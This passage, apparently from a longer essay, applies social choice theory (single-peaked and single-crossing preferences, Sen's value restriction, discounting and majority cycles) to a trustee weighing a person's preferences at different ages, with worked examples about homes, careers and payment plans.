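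A cycle can also arise if the selves judge the options on two scales, even if every self prefers the option nearer to its ideal. Suppose the flat and the cottage have four rooms each and the house has nine, and one room of difference matters as much as one kilometre of difference. At 25 the person's ideal is a four-room home 1 kilometre from the centre. At 45 it is eight rooms at 6 kilometres, and at 65 it is two rooms at 6 kilometres. The straight-line distances from each ideal to the three homes are as follows.

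| Age | To C | To S | To V | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | C, S, V |
| 45 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.7 | S, V, C |
| 65 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 4.5 | V, C, S |

These are the rankings that produced the original cycle. On location alone, the selves at 45 and 65 would share the ranking S, V, C. The cycle comes from the change in how much space the person wants.

The economist Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that an odd number of voters still has a Condorcet winner when the options branch, provided that they form a tree (a network without loops) and each voter likes options less the further they lie from the favourite along any branch. A cycle can still occur below the winner, as in the example of the house by the sea. If the house is at the centre of a star with C, S and V at the tips, the preferences of all three selves fit the tree.

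### Testing for an unknown line

A trustee may know the selves' rankings without knowing what scale, if any, underlies them. Checking every possible order of the options soon becomes impractical, since there are more than 1.8 million ways to order ten homes, even counting each order and its reverse as one.

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published the first efficient test in 1986. If a self's ranking is single-peaked on a line, its top two options, its top three and so on each form an unbroken stretch of that line. Their method writes each of these sets as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each option, and checks whether some order of the columns puts the ones in every row next to each other. Later researchers found a faster method, whose running time is proportional to the number of selves times the number of options. Elkind and colleagues describe it as a procedure that fills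 the line from the ends inwards.

1. Find every option that some self ranks last among those not yet placed. If there are three or more, no line fits. If there are two, put them at opposite ends of the unfilled part of the line. If there is only one, put it at the left end and repeat.
2. Once both sides have an option, call the innermost ones l (left) and r (right), and again find the options that some self ranks last among the rest. Suppose a self ranks such an option x below l but above r, and prefers some other unplaced option to x. Then x must go next to r. If it went next to l, it would lie between two options that this self prefers to it. If the self ranks x below r but above l, x must go next to l.
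3. If two options need the same place, or one option needs to be on both sides, no line fits. If the rankings leave the choice open, either side will do. Continue until at most one option is left, and put it in the gap.

For example, suppose three successive selves rank five homes, best first, as u, t, q, r, p; then u, t, r, q, p; and then t, u, r, p, q. The homes p and q each come last for some self, so they go at the ends, with p on the left. Every self likes r least of the other three homes. The first self ranks r below q and above p, so r must go next to p. The homes t and u can go in either order, so both p, r, t, u, q and p, r, u, t, q are valid lines.

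The procedure also detects failures that the last-place test misses. Suppose one self ranks four homes C, S, F, V and another ranks them V, S, F, C. These rankings pass the last-place test because at most two homes in any set of three come last. The procedure puts C and V at the ends of the line and must then place F, which both selves rank below S. The first ranking requires F to be next to V, but the second requires it to be next to C, so no line fits both.

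If the test succeeds, the selves it covers can't form a majority cycle, even if nobody can say what the line represents. But a later self may not fit the same line. With three homes and only two selves, the test always succeeds, because at least one home is ranked last by neither self and can go in the middle. A trustee who tested the 25-year-old and the 45-year-old in the original example would find a valid line with the house in the middle, and the 65-year-old's ranking would still complete the cycle.

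Rankings are less likely to fit a line by chance when there are more options. Four of the six possible rankings of three homes are single-peaked on any given line, compared with 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten homes. If many selves' rankings of ten homes all fit one line, the trustee therefore has better evidence that the person has been using a single scale. To predict whether the next self will use it too, the trustee still needs to know what the scale measures and why the person cares about it.

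## When the weight given to a value changes

A person's ranking can also change because they come to care more about one value than another, while their view of what each option offers stays the same. Suppose the trust also offers to pay for training in one of three careers, P, M and T, and the person will then keep that career for life. All the selves agree that, out of ten, P scores 10 for income and 0 for free time, M scores 4 for both, and T scores 0 for income and 10 for free time.

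A self that gives free time a weight w, between 0 and 1, gives income the weight 1 − w and values a career at (1 − w) times its income score plus w times its free-time score. P is therefore worth 10(1 − w), T is worth 10w, and M is worth 4 whatever the weight. In this example, the person gives free time more weight at each successive age.

| Age | Weight on free time | P | M | T | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
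| 25 | 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | P, M, T |
| 35 | 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | P, M, T |
| 45 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | P, T, M |
| 55 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 | T, P, M |
| 65 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | T, M, P |

P beats M by 4 to 1 and T by 3 to 2, and T beats M by 3 to 2, so the majority ranking is P, T, M. This is the person's ranking at 45, when the weight on free time is the median of the five. There is no cycle, even though the profile isn't single-peaked because each option comes last at some age (T at 25 and 35, M at 45 and 55, and P at 65).

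### Single-crossing preferences

A profile is *single-crossing* if the selves can be ordered so that each pair of options changes places at most once. Single-peakedness instead requires an ordering of the options. In the table, M and T change places between 35 and 45, P and T between 45 and 55, and P and M between 55 and 65.

Economists have used the single-crossing condition to study votes on income tax. As Elkind and colleagues explain, voters with low incomes gain most from the benefits that a high tax pays for. If one voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, every voter with a smaller income should too, so the preference between any two rates switches at most once as income rises. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several conditions from earlier work on majority voting either imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it.

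*Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* credits the main result to the economist Paul Rothstein, who showed in 1991 that a single-crossing profile has a *representative voter*, someone whose ranking is the same as the majority relation. To prove this, suppose there are 2k − 1 selves with equal votes, none indifferent between any two options, and number them in single-crossing order, so that self k is in the middle. For any two options, let x be the one that self k prefers and y the other.

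The selves at the two ends can't both prefer y, because the pair would then change places once before self k and again after it. So at least one of them prefers x. Every self between that one and self k must also prefer x, or the pair would change places twice. Counting self k, at least k of the 2k − 1 selves prefer x, which is a majority. This is true of every pair, so the majority relation is the same as self k's ranking, which, like every self's ranking, contains no cycle.

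An even number of selves has two in the middle. One option beats another exactly when both middle selves prefer it, and the two options tie if the middle selves disagree. Without the 65-year-old, for example, the middle selves are those at 35 and 45. Both put P first, but they disagree about M and T, so M and T tie.

If the selves have unequal votes, a trustee can add up the votes along the order until the total passes half. The self that takes the total past half decides every comparison, because it has more than half of the votes when combined with either the selves before it or the selves after it. Suppose the person holds the five weights for 8, 8, 9, 10 and 20 years, and each year has one vote. The fourth self takes the total past half of the 55 votes, so the majority ranking is that self's ranking, T, P, M.

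When preferences are single-crossing, the trustee can use the middle self's whole ranking. If the college closes its course for P, the majority's second choice is T, the same as the 45-year-old's. Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee this. In the remote farmhouse example, none of the three selves held the majority ranking, so their preferences can't be single-crossing. But if all the selves measure distance from their ideals in the same way, their preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, because the ranking of any two homes reverses only once, when the ideal passes the midpoint between them.

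Puppe and Slinko asked which sets of rankings guarantee a representative voter whenever an odd number of voters hold rankings from the set. Apart from single-crossing sets, they found only a special kind with exactly four rankings. For example, a person might always prefer homes a and b to homes c and d, while their order within each pair can change independently. The four possible rankings are a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, d, c. These don't fit a single-crossing order, but at least one voter always agrees with the majority on both pairs.

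### Why a shifting weight between two values is safe

Let x₁ and x₂ be option x's scores on two values, and y₁ and y₂ those of option y. For a self that gives the second value a weight of w, x is worth more than y by

(1 − w)(x₁ − y₁) + w(x₂ − y₂).

This difference is a straight line when plotted against w, so it equals zero at no more than one value of w unless the two options have identical scores. When the selves are ordered by weight, the ranking of each pair of options therefore reverses at most once, so the profile is single-crossing.

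If x is better by a points on the first value and y is better by b points on the second, they change places at w = a/(a + b). If one option is better on both values, the pair never changes places. P and T change places at 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5, P and M at 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and M and T at 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. The trustee doesn't need to measure the weights exactly, because the majority ranking is P, T, M as long as the middle weight lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

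The selves don't have to add up scores in this way. One of Gans and Smart's conditions concerns the *marginal rate of substitution*, which here is the income a self would give up for a little more free time. If each self has a higher rate than the one before at every combination of income and free time, then once one self prefers the career with more free time, every later self will too.

A weighted sum has a further advantage when the options are uncertain. Suppose the trust offers an even chance of training for P or for T. The expected scores of this gamble are 5 for income and 5 for free time, so one can treat it as a fourth career with fixed scores, and the profile is still single-crossing. (The gamble is worth 5 to every self and M only 4, so all five would rather toss a coin between P and T than have M.)

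Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, worked out which utility functions remain single-crossing when the options include gambles. Their slides, *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, give the answer for people who maximise expected utility. For every pair of gambles to change places at most once, a self's utility for outcome a must have the form

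g₁(a)f₁ + g₂(a)f₂ + c,

where g₁ and g₂ are two scores that are the same for all selves, while f₁, f₂ and c depend on the self. The term c is the same for every outcome and doesn't affect the ranking. If f₁ and f₂ are positive, their ratio must move in one direction along the order of selves. In other words, each self combines the same two sets of preferences, and the weight shifts steadily from one set to the other.

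Each of the two scores can cover many things. A person might move from one set of priorities, with fixed weights on money, status and adventure, to another with fixed weights on family, health and quiet. If every self's utility is a mixture of these two sets, the difference in utility between any two options is still linear in the mixing weight. *Convex Choice* (2024) states more generally that a utility function has a version of the single-crossing property whenever it is linear, apart from a constant, in the numbers that describe what the chooser cares about.

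A shifting weight between two fixed values can't produce the original cycle among the flat, the house and the cottage. In a single-crossing order of three selves, the middle one must share every preference on which the other two agree, and none of these three selves does. The 25- and 65-year-olds prefer the flat to the house, but the 45-year-old doesn't. The 25- and 45-year-olds prefer the house to the cottage, but the 65-year-old doesn't. The 45- and 65-year-olds prefer the cottage to the flat, but the 25-year-old doesn't. The person's priorities must therefore have changed in a more complicated way, for instance among three or more values.

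### When nobody's favourite is the compromise

Career M shows how a profile can be single-crossing without being single-peaked. M lies between P and T on both values, but it is such a poor compromise that no self puts it first. If M scored 6 for both values instead of 4, it would be the favourite at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and would never come last. The profile would then be single-peaked with M in the middle, and M would win.

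Elkind and colleagues prove that a single-crossing profile is always single-peaked if every option is some self's favourite. The options are lined up as the first self ranks them. Suppose that self ranks x above y and y above z, and a later self ranks y below both x and z. Some self has y as its favourite, and it must come before the later self, since otherwise y and z would change places twice, which cannot happen in a single-crossing profile. But then x and y change places twice, because the first self prefers x, the self whose favourite is y prefers y, and the later self prefers x. So no self can rank the middle option of any three below both of the others, and the profile is single-peaked.

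If three options each come last for some self, a trustee should therefore check whether there is an option that no self puts first. If there isn't, the profile is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing.

### Finding the middle self from the rankings

The trustee can find the order of the selves from how the person ranked the careers at each age, without knowing the weights, or even the values, that produced those rankings.

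1. Take any self and find the one that disagrees with it about the most pairs. If the profile is single-crossing, that self belongs at one end of the order.
2. Sort the other selves by the number of pairs on which they disagree with the self at the end. Along a single-crossing order this number can't fall, because a pair that has changed places doesn't change back.
3. Check that each pair changes places at most once along the resulting order. If some pair changes more often, the profile isn't single-crossing.

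The trustee starts with the 45-year-old's ranking of the careers (P, T, M). The selves at 25, 35 and 55 each disagree with it on one pair, and the self at 65 disagrees on two, so the 65-year-old goes at one end of the order. The 65-year-old disagrees with the 55-year-old on one pair, with the 45-year-old on two, and with the two youngest selves on all three. Sorting the selves by these counts recovers the order by weight, with the 45-year-old in the middle.

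Elkind and colleagues show that if all the rankings are different, the order is unique apart from its reverse. Selves with identical rankings can swap places, but this doesn't affect the ranking in the middle. A single-peaked profile may fit many different lines, so we often learn less from it about what the person's preferences have in common.

### Testing a life for returning preferences

When the weight on free time rises with age, ordering the selves by weight also orders them by age. But the proof of Rothstein's theorem doesn't depend on weights. If a person's ranking of each pair of options reverses at most once in their life, for whatever reason, the profile is single-crossing when the selves are ordered by age. With an odd number of selves and equal votes, the majority ranking is then the ranking of the middle self by age, so there is no cycle.

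A majority cycle therefore requires a returning preference, such as the one for the flat over the house in the original example. If the 65-year-old had still preferred the house to the flat, no cycle could have occurred, however much the rest of the ranking had changed.

A trustee can narrow the search further by listing the returning preferences and checking only the sets of three options that include a pair with one of those preferences. With an odd number of selves and no indifference, a majority cycle of any length includes three options that form a cycle by themselves. At least one pair of those three must have a returning preference, since the proof applies to any three options taken alone.

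If each year has one vote and no pair of options changes places more than once, the ranking that the person holds halfway through the counted years decides. For an adult life from 20 to 80, this is the ranking at 50. The trustee then needs to know only that ranking, but has to forecast whether any pair will change places again. By 45 the person has switched from preferring the flat to preferring the house, and the record up to then doesn't show whether they will want the flat again at 65.

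As with the ideal distance that moved back and forth, returning to an earlier preference doesn't create a cycle by itself. Holding the same five weights on free time in a different order could make the person return to some earlier preferences, but it wouldn't change the result of any vote on the careers.

For three selves and three options, 114 of the 216 possible profiles include a returning preference, but only 12 of these contain a cycle. In such a cycle, each self loses the vote on a different pair, and the returning preference is on the pair where the middle self loses. In the three-homes example, if the rankings at 25 and 65 stay as they are and the 45-year-old prefers the house to the flat, that self could rank the homes S, C, V; S, V, C; or V, S, C. Only the second ranking completes the cycle.

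Small steps don't rule out a cycle either. The person could move between the three original rankings by swapping only two neighbouring homes at a time:

| Age | Ranking | Swap since the previous age |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | C, S, V | |
| 35 | S, C, V | flat and house |
| 45 | S, V, C | flat and cottage |
| 55 | V, S, C | house and cottage |
| 65 | V, C, S | flat and house again |

If all five selves have equal votes, there is no cycle: the majority ranks the house first, the cottage second and the flat third. But suppose the person holds the rankings at 25, 45 and 65 for ten years each and the two in between for one year each. With one vote for each year, the flat beats the house by 20 to 12, the house beats the cottage by 21 to 11, and the cottage beats the flat by 21 to 11. Gradual change then produces the same cycle as an abrupt change, because the last swap undoes the first.

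According to Elkind and colleagues, a person who never undoes a swap can hold at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings of m options, one more than the number of pairs. That is 4 rankings for three homes and 46 for ten. Someone who keeps re-ranking the same ten homes must therefore eventually undo a swap.

### How growing patience can produce a cycle

Even a steady change in a single trait, such as patience, can lead a person to drop a preference and later return to it, depending on how the trait affects the comparisons. Economists describe patience by a *discount factor*, δ, by which a person multiplies the value of a payment for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.5, a payment is worth half as much if it comes one period later and a quarter as much if it comes two periods later. With a factor of 1, delay makes no difference.

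Suppose the trust will pay the person three instalments, at ages 70, 75 and 80, and offers plans A, B and C (here C is a plan, not the flat). Amounts are in thousands of pounds. The person becomes more patient with age. Each self discounts the instalments to the date of the first, so it values a plan at the first instalment plus δ times the second plus δ² times the third, where δ is that self's discount factor over a five-year period.

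| Age | Discount factor | A (55, 2, 64) | B (30, 74, 16) | C (38, 44, 40) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 72 | 71 | 70 | A, B, C |
| 45 | 0.75 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 | B, C, A |
| 65 | 1 | 121 | 120 | 122 | C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The cycle doesn't depend on the common starting date. If each self discounted the payments back to its own age instead, it would multiply all three of its totals by the same number and keep the same ranking.

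The person prefers A to B at 25, B to A at 45, and A to B again at 65, although their patience has only increased. A pays more than B in the first and last instalments and much less in the second. The difference in value is

25 − 72δ + 48δ².

This is curved and crosses zero twice, at about 0.55 and 0.95. The impatient self prefers A for its large first instalment. The 45-year-old prefers B because its large second instalment matters more to them. The most patient self cares only about the total, so they prefer A, whose total is slightly higher.

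The amounts at stake are small, since no self's best and worst plans differ by more than £2,000 in value. But the cycle remains if the discount factor is anywhere from 0.39 to 0.54 at age 25, from 0.64 to 0.86 at 45, and from 0.96 to 1 at 65.

In *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, Quah and Strulovici (2012) studied the general problem behind this example, which is that the sum of two functions that each cross zero at most once can cross it more than once. They found that a condition called *signed-ratio monotonicity* prevents this. In *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) state that all weighted averages of a family of single-crossing functions are single-crossing if and only if the family satisfies this condition.

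For two functions that can each cross only from negative to positive, the condition applies wherever one is negative and the other positive. The size of the negative one, divided by the positive one, must never rise as the trait increases. In the comparison of A and B, the first two instalments together favour B by 72δ − 25, and the third favours A by 48δ². Dividing A's advantage by B's gives about 1.09 at age 25, 0.93 at 45 and 1.02 at 65. The ratio falls below 1 and then rises above it again, so the preference switches from A to B and back to A.

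### Majority votes on payments over time

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) show that such cycles are a general feature of votes on streams of consumption. They consider groups that must share one stream, such as a household or a committee, and suggest that the members could also be different motives within one person. The member with the median discount factor does not always decide the vote, unlike the median self when selves differ in the weights they give two values. In the example above, the 45-year-old has the median factor and prefers B to A, but is outvoted by the other two.

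Their own example has members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. If we replace their symbols with convenient numbers, the streams are (100, 100, 100), (101, 94, 106) and (102, 94, 103). The second beats the first because the least and most patient members prefer it. The third beats the second because the two less patient members prefer it, and the first beats the third because the two more patient members prefer it. Jackson and Yariv explain in slides from 2012 that impatient members care most about short-term consumption, patient ones about the total, and moderately patient ones about how it is spread over time.

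The theorem on majority rule covers three or more members who all get the same satisfaction from a given amount of consumption in a single period, and it does not restrict which consumption streams are available. If no majority shares a discount factor, majority preferences over some of these streams form a cycle.

The reason is easiest to see with three selves and three instalments, where the difference in value between two plans is a quadratic function of δ. A quadratic can take any chosen values at three different points, so one can design a pair of plans that divides the selves in any way. The plans in the table come from this method. At the three ages, A's value minus B's is 1, −2 and 1, and B's value minus C's is 1, 1 and −2. These numbers fix the differences between the plans' instalments, and any amounts with those differences will work.

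Giving some selves more votes doesn't rule out cycles in general. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the work, extends the finding to voting methods in which no member is a dictator. But the theorem shows only that some streams form a cycle. If the trust offers three particular plans, the trustee still has to compare them and may find no cycle.

Some restricted choices never produce a majority cycle. With only two instalments, the difference between two plans is linear in δ, so the ranking of any two plans reverses at most once as δ rises, and the median self decides. The same is true if every plan consists of a single payment. For example, a self prefers £20,000 in ten years to £10,000 now if its discount factor for the whole ten years is above one half, and so does every more patient self. Cycles become possible when plans have three or more payments, because one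 plan can then pay more than another both early and late but less in between.

The trustee might instead average the selves' valuations, which can't produce a cycle. In the example, averaging doesn't decide between the plans, because each plan's three values add up to 285.5. Averaging can also make choices inconsistent over time, as Jackson and Yariv illustrate with two people, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Together they value 10 units now at 20 and 15 units one period later at 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both payments are one period further away, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they choose to wait for the 15. When the earlier payment falls due, they will prefer to take the 10.

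Jackson and Yariv prove that this *present bias* appears whenever a weighted average includes people who get the same satisfaction from each amount but have different discount factors. For a trustee, the reversal occurs only if the trustee restarts the discounting at each new date. If the trustee always counts from one fixed date, as the selves do in the table, the average ranking of the plans never changes. The trustee then has to stick to the plan even if a fresh calculation would favour another.

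The conflict over plans may also disappear if the person can borrow and save freely at a single interest rate. Every self should then prefer the plan with the highest market value, because it can pay for any pattern of spending the other plans could, with money left over. At an interest rate of zero, that is plan C, with a total of £122,000. The selves may still disagree about when to spend the money, and votes on that question can also form a cycle.

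## The exact condition for no cycle under any weighting of the selves

Preferences that are single-peaked or single-crossing rule out a majority cycle however many votes each self has, but so do some preferences that are neither. *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a weaker sufficient condition. Whenever that condition fails, some weighting of the selves produces a cycle, so no weaker condition is enough for a trustee who knows which rankings a person has held but not how much each self should count.

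### Value restriction

A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three options includes one that no self ranks best of the three, one that no self ranks in the middle, or one that no self ranks worst. The option and the position it never takes can differ between sets. As before, we assume no self is indifferent between two options.

The middle home of any three on a line is never ranked worst if every self has single-peaked preferences along that line, and never ranked best if every self has single-caved preferences along it. An option is never ranked second of three if every self puts it either above both of the others or below both.

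For example, a person might always rank the village cottage (V) either first or last, but sometimes change their mind about whether they prefer the city flat (C) or the suburban house (S). Their successive selves could then hold the rankings VCS, VSC, CSV and SCV, with the favourite listed first. Each home comes last for some self, so the rankings aren't single-peaked along any line. They aren't single-crossing either, because no order of the four rankings lets each pair of homes change places at most once. But there can be no cycle under any weighting, because the selves that prefer the cottage to the flat are exactly those that prefer it to the house. The cottage therefore beats both, loses to both or ties with both.

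The economist Ken-ichi Inada described a larger class of such preferences in 1964, now called *group-separable*. Suppose the trust adds a remote farmhouse to the list, and the person decides whether they prefer town or country, then ranks the two homes on each side. Each of these three preferences can reverse independently, which allows eight rankings of the four homes. Of any three homes, two are on the same side, and every self ranks the third above both or below both. The person can therefore reverse any of these preferences as often as they like without creating a cycle.

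### The forbidden triple

If we write C, S and V clockwise around a circle, three of the six rankings read clockwise (CSV, SVC and VCS) and the other three read anticlockwise (CVS, VSC and SCV). Any clockwise ranking and any anticlockwise ranking have exactly one home in the same position.

| | CVS | VSC | SCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | C best | S middle | V worst |
| SVC | V middle | C worst | S best |
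| VCS | S worst | V best | C middle |

For example, the flat comes first only in CSV and CVS, so it is never best exactly when no self holds either ranking. The other eight cells work the same way. A profile of three options is therefore value-restricted exactly when it lacks at least one clockwise and at least one anticlockwise ranking. Elsholtz and List (2005) reduce Sen's condition to these nine cases in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*.

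Suppose the flat beats the house, the house beats the cottage and the cottage beats the flat. The selves that prefer the flat to the house have more than half of the total weight, and so do those that prefer the house to the cottage. These two groups must share at least one self, whose ranking is CSV. The same argument for the other pairs of majorities shows that some self ranks the homes SVC and another ranks them VCS. A cycle in this direction therefore requires all three clockwise rankings, and a cycle in the opposite direction requires all three anticlockwise ones. Either set of three rankings is a *forbidden triple*.

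Conversely, if a forbidden triple occurs, a trustee who gives those three selves one vote each and the others none will get the original cycle. The cycle remains if the others get a small enough positive weight.

With more than three options, the argument applies to each set of three. As with single-peaked preferences, it also covers ties. If x beats y and y beats z, but x loses to or ties with z, all three rankings of a forbidden triple occur. Without a forbidden triple, x must therefore beat z. This also rules out longer cycles, because the first option in the cycle would beat every later one, including the last, which was supposed to beat it.

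Puppe and Slinko list five equivalent statements about a set of rankings: (1) majority votes never form a cycle, however many voters hold each ranking; (2) the relation "beats" is always transitive; (3) with an odd number of voters, "beats" always ranks all the options; (4) every three options satisfy Sen's condition; and (5) no three options and three rankings form a forbidden triple. Benjamin Ward published the fifth condition in 1965.

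Sen's theorem also covers selves that are indifferent between some options. As Elsholtz and List explain, if a self ranks the flat and the house equal and the cottage below them, the flat and the house each count as both best and middle. Sen assumed that, for every three options, the number of voters who are not indifferent among all three is odd.

### How much room the condition leaves

A set of rankings that can never produce a majority cycle is called a *Condorcet domain*. The table gives the largest number of rankings such a set can contain, next to the numbers for the two narrower restrictions.

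| Options | All rankings | Value-restricted | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 | 29 |

Most of these figures come from Elkind and colleagues, who in 2022 listed the largest sets for seven and eight options as unknown. Puppe and Slinko (2024) report in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* that a computer search has since found the largest set for eight options, which has 224 rankings. They also report 18 essentially different Condorcet domains on four options to which no ranking can be added, and 688 on five.

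Value restriction therefore permits many more patterns of change than a single scale does, but it still excludes most combinations of rankings. A person who only ever switches between two rankings can't complete a forbidden triple, but one who has held ten different rankings of four homes must have done so.

### What the condition settles for a life

People can reasonably disagree about whether each outlook or each year should have one vote, whether past selves count, and how much closeness to the present self matters. If the person's rankings are value-restricted, no way of settling these questions can create a cycle, though it can change which option wins. In the example where every self ranks the cottage either best or worst, the cottage wins if the selves that rank it best hold more than half of the votes, and loses to both of the other homes if they hold less than half.

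The condition also helps when the future is uncertain. A trustee can list every ranking the person might hold at 65 and test them all together with the rankings at 25 and 45. If the combined set is value-restricted, there is no cycle whichever ranking the person holds at 65, and none if each possible self gets a vote in proportion to its probability. In the example of the three homes, the rankings at 25 and 45 are CSV and SVC, so the trustee needs to rule out only VCS at 65, because any one of the other five rankings would produce no cycle.

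Puppe and Slinko also prove a result that applies when the vote itself changes the person's mind. Suppose an odd number of equally weighted selves vote, and the person then adopts the majority ranking, which may be one that no self held before. If the old rankings were value-restricted, adding the new one can't create a cycle. Suppose it did form a forbidden triple with two of the old rankings. We could then replace it with the votes of the selves that produced it, give each of the other two rankings as many votes as there were selves, and still get a cycle. But these votes use only the old rankings, and value restriction rules out a cycle among those.

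### When one count has no cycle

A profile can contain a forbidden triple and still have no cycle under a particular set of weights. This was true of the person who held the three original rankings for 20, 40 and 15 years, because the 40-year ranking had more weight than the other two combined. Of the 7,776 possible profiles of five equally weighted selves and three options, 2,460 contain a forbidden triple but only 540 have a cycle.

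For a known set of weights, Elsholtz and List give an exact test, a version of a result by Miller. A ranking and its reverse oppose each other in every comparison, so only the difference between their weights matters. We therefore subtract the weight of VSC from that of CSV, the weight of CVS from that of SVC, and the weight of SCV from that of VCS. There is a cycle exactly when these three differences are all positive or all negative and, ignoring their signs, each is smaller than the sum of the other two.

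CSV and VCS rank the flat above the house and SVC ranks it below, so the flat's margin over the house is the sum of the net weights of CSV and VCS, minus the net weight of SVC. Each of the other two margins likewise adds two net weights and subtracts the third. All three margins are positive exactly when each net weight is smaller than the other two combined. With 20, 40 and 15 years there is no cycle, because 40 is more than 20 plus 15.

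A ranking held only briefly can still complete a cycle, but only when the longer-held rankings lasted for nearly equal times. If a person held only the three clockwise rankings, one for six months and the other two for longer, there would be a cycle exactly when the times spent holding those two differed by less than six months.

Elsholtz and List doubt that anyone will find an appealing generalisation of Sen's condition. They call a condition simple if it depends only on which rankings occur and not on how many voters hold each. Any simple condition that guarantees no cycle must exclude every forbidden triple, since three selves with those rankings and equal votes would produce a cycle. A condition that permits more profiles has to depend on the weights, and a trustee who relies on it has to defend those weights.

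### Why small steps are not enough

The earlier path from CSV through SCV, SVC and VSC to VCS swaps only two neighbouring homes at each step, but its first, third and fifth rankings form a forbidden triple. Any path through five different rankings of three homes must contain such a triple, because a value-restricted set has at most four rankings.

Whether this path produces a cycle depends on how long the person holds each ranking. If the person holds CSV, SVC and VCS for t years each and the two rankings in between for s years each, the net weights are t − s, t and t − s. These can form a triangle only if t is less than 2(t − s), that is, if t is more than twice s. For example, if the person holds each of the three main rankings for 15 years and each transition takes seven years, there is still a cycle, because the flat beats the house by 30 to 29. If each transition takes eight years, the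 house beats the flat by 31 to 30 and there is no cycle.

Slow transitions can therefore prevent a cycle by giving intermediate outlooks more votes, but only if votes depend on duration and the transitions are long enough. Preference drift, meaning change by small steps, does not rule out a cycle for a person who spends most of their life settled in three outlooks and passes quickly between them.

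### When several values change

A forbidden triple can't arise when the selves only shift weight between two fixed values, but it can when they shift weight among three. Suppose all the selves agree on the following scores for the homes.

| Home | Work and friends | Space for children | Ease in old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 6 | 10 |

If the person cares only about work and friends at 25, only about space for children at 45 and only about ease in old age at 65, the rankings are CSV, SVC and VCS, which produce the original cycle.

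A less extreme change in priorities can also produce a cycle. Suppose the leading value at each age has a weight of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. At 25 the flat is then worth 5.8, the house 5.4 and the cottage 4.8. At 45 the house is worth 5.8, the cottage 5.4 and the flat 4.8. At 65 the cottage is worth 5.8, the flat 5.4 and the house 4.8. The cycle remains even though each value's weight varies only between 0.3 and 0.4. Any weight above one third for the leading value has the same effect if the other two share the rest equally.

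Each self's weights are a point in a triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one value. The points at which a self would value the flat and the house equally form a straight line across the triangle, and the same is true for any other two homes with different scores. A person whose priorities move in a straight line crosses each of these lines at most once. A person who turns from work towards children and then towards old age follows a bent path, which can cross the same line twice and bring back an earlier preference.

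The cycle also depends on which homes are available. A fourth home that scored 6 on every value would be worth 6 to every self. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, all three selves would rank it first, so the cycle among the other three homes would not affect the choice. Looking for such a home is often more useful to a trustee than settling how much each self should count.

### Ideals in two or more dimensions

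Each self may have an ideal combination of, say, distance from the city and number of rooms, rather than a set of weights on fixed scores. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how rarely majority voting has a stable result in this setting. Suppose the number of equally weighted selves is odd, their preferences vary smoothly, and exactly one has its ideal at a given point inside the range of options. For this point to be unbeaten, the other selves must divide into pairs that want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. If each self judges homes by their straight-line distance from its ideal, each pair's ideals must lie on opposite sides of the point, on a line through it.

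The three ideals in the earlier example of location and size form a triangle, so Plott's condition fails. If a home does not lie on the line through two of the ideals, the selves with those ideals both prefer the nearest home on that line. No home can lie on all three lines, so every possible home loses to some other.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the instability can spread across the whole space. If an odd number of voters judge options by straight-line distance in two or more dimensions, and no point is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever sets the order of the votes could start from a home that suits all three selves fairly well and finish with one that all three consider worse.

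These theorems assume that every point in the space is available. A trust choosing from a short list of homes may have a Condorcet winner, and even a value-restricted profile, although the selves care about several things.

But knowing that two scales are enough to describe a person's preferences does little to rule out cycles. Elkind and colleagues consider a definition of single-peakedness in several dimensions that requires a self to prefer one option to another only when the first lies between the self's favourite and the second on every scale. They prove that every profile of up to four options meets this definition with two scales, and every profile of up to sixteen does with three. A trustee can therefore always find two scales that fit a person's rankings of three or four homes, even if those rankings produce a cycle.

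### Checking the condition

*An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) uses the term *never condition* for a requirement that a particular option never take a particular place when three options are ranked. To test for value restriction, a trustee checks whether each set of three options satisfies at least one never condition.

1. List the different rankings the person has held or may come to hold, ignoring repetitions and durations. If there are only one or two, stop, because there can be no cycle.
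2. Take three options, cross the others out of every ranking, and note which of the six possible orders of the three remain.
3. If all three clockwise orders remain, or all three anticlockwise ones, there is a forbidden triple. Otherwise the three options satisfy a never condition.
4. Repeat for every set of three options. If none contains a forbidden triple, the profile is value-restricted.

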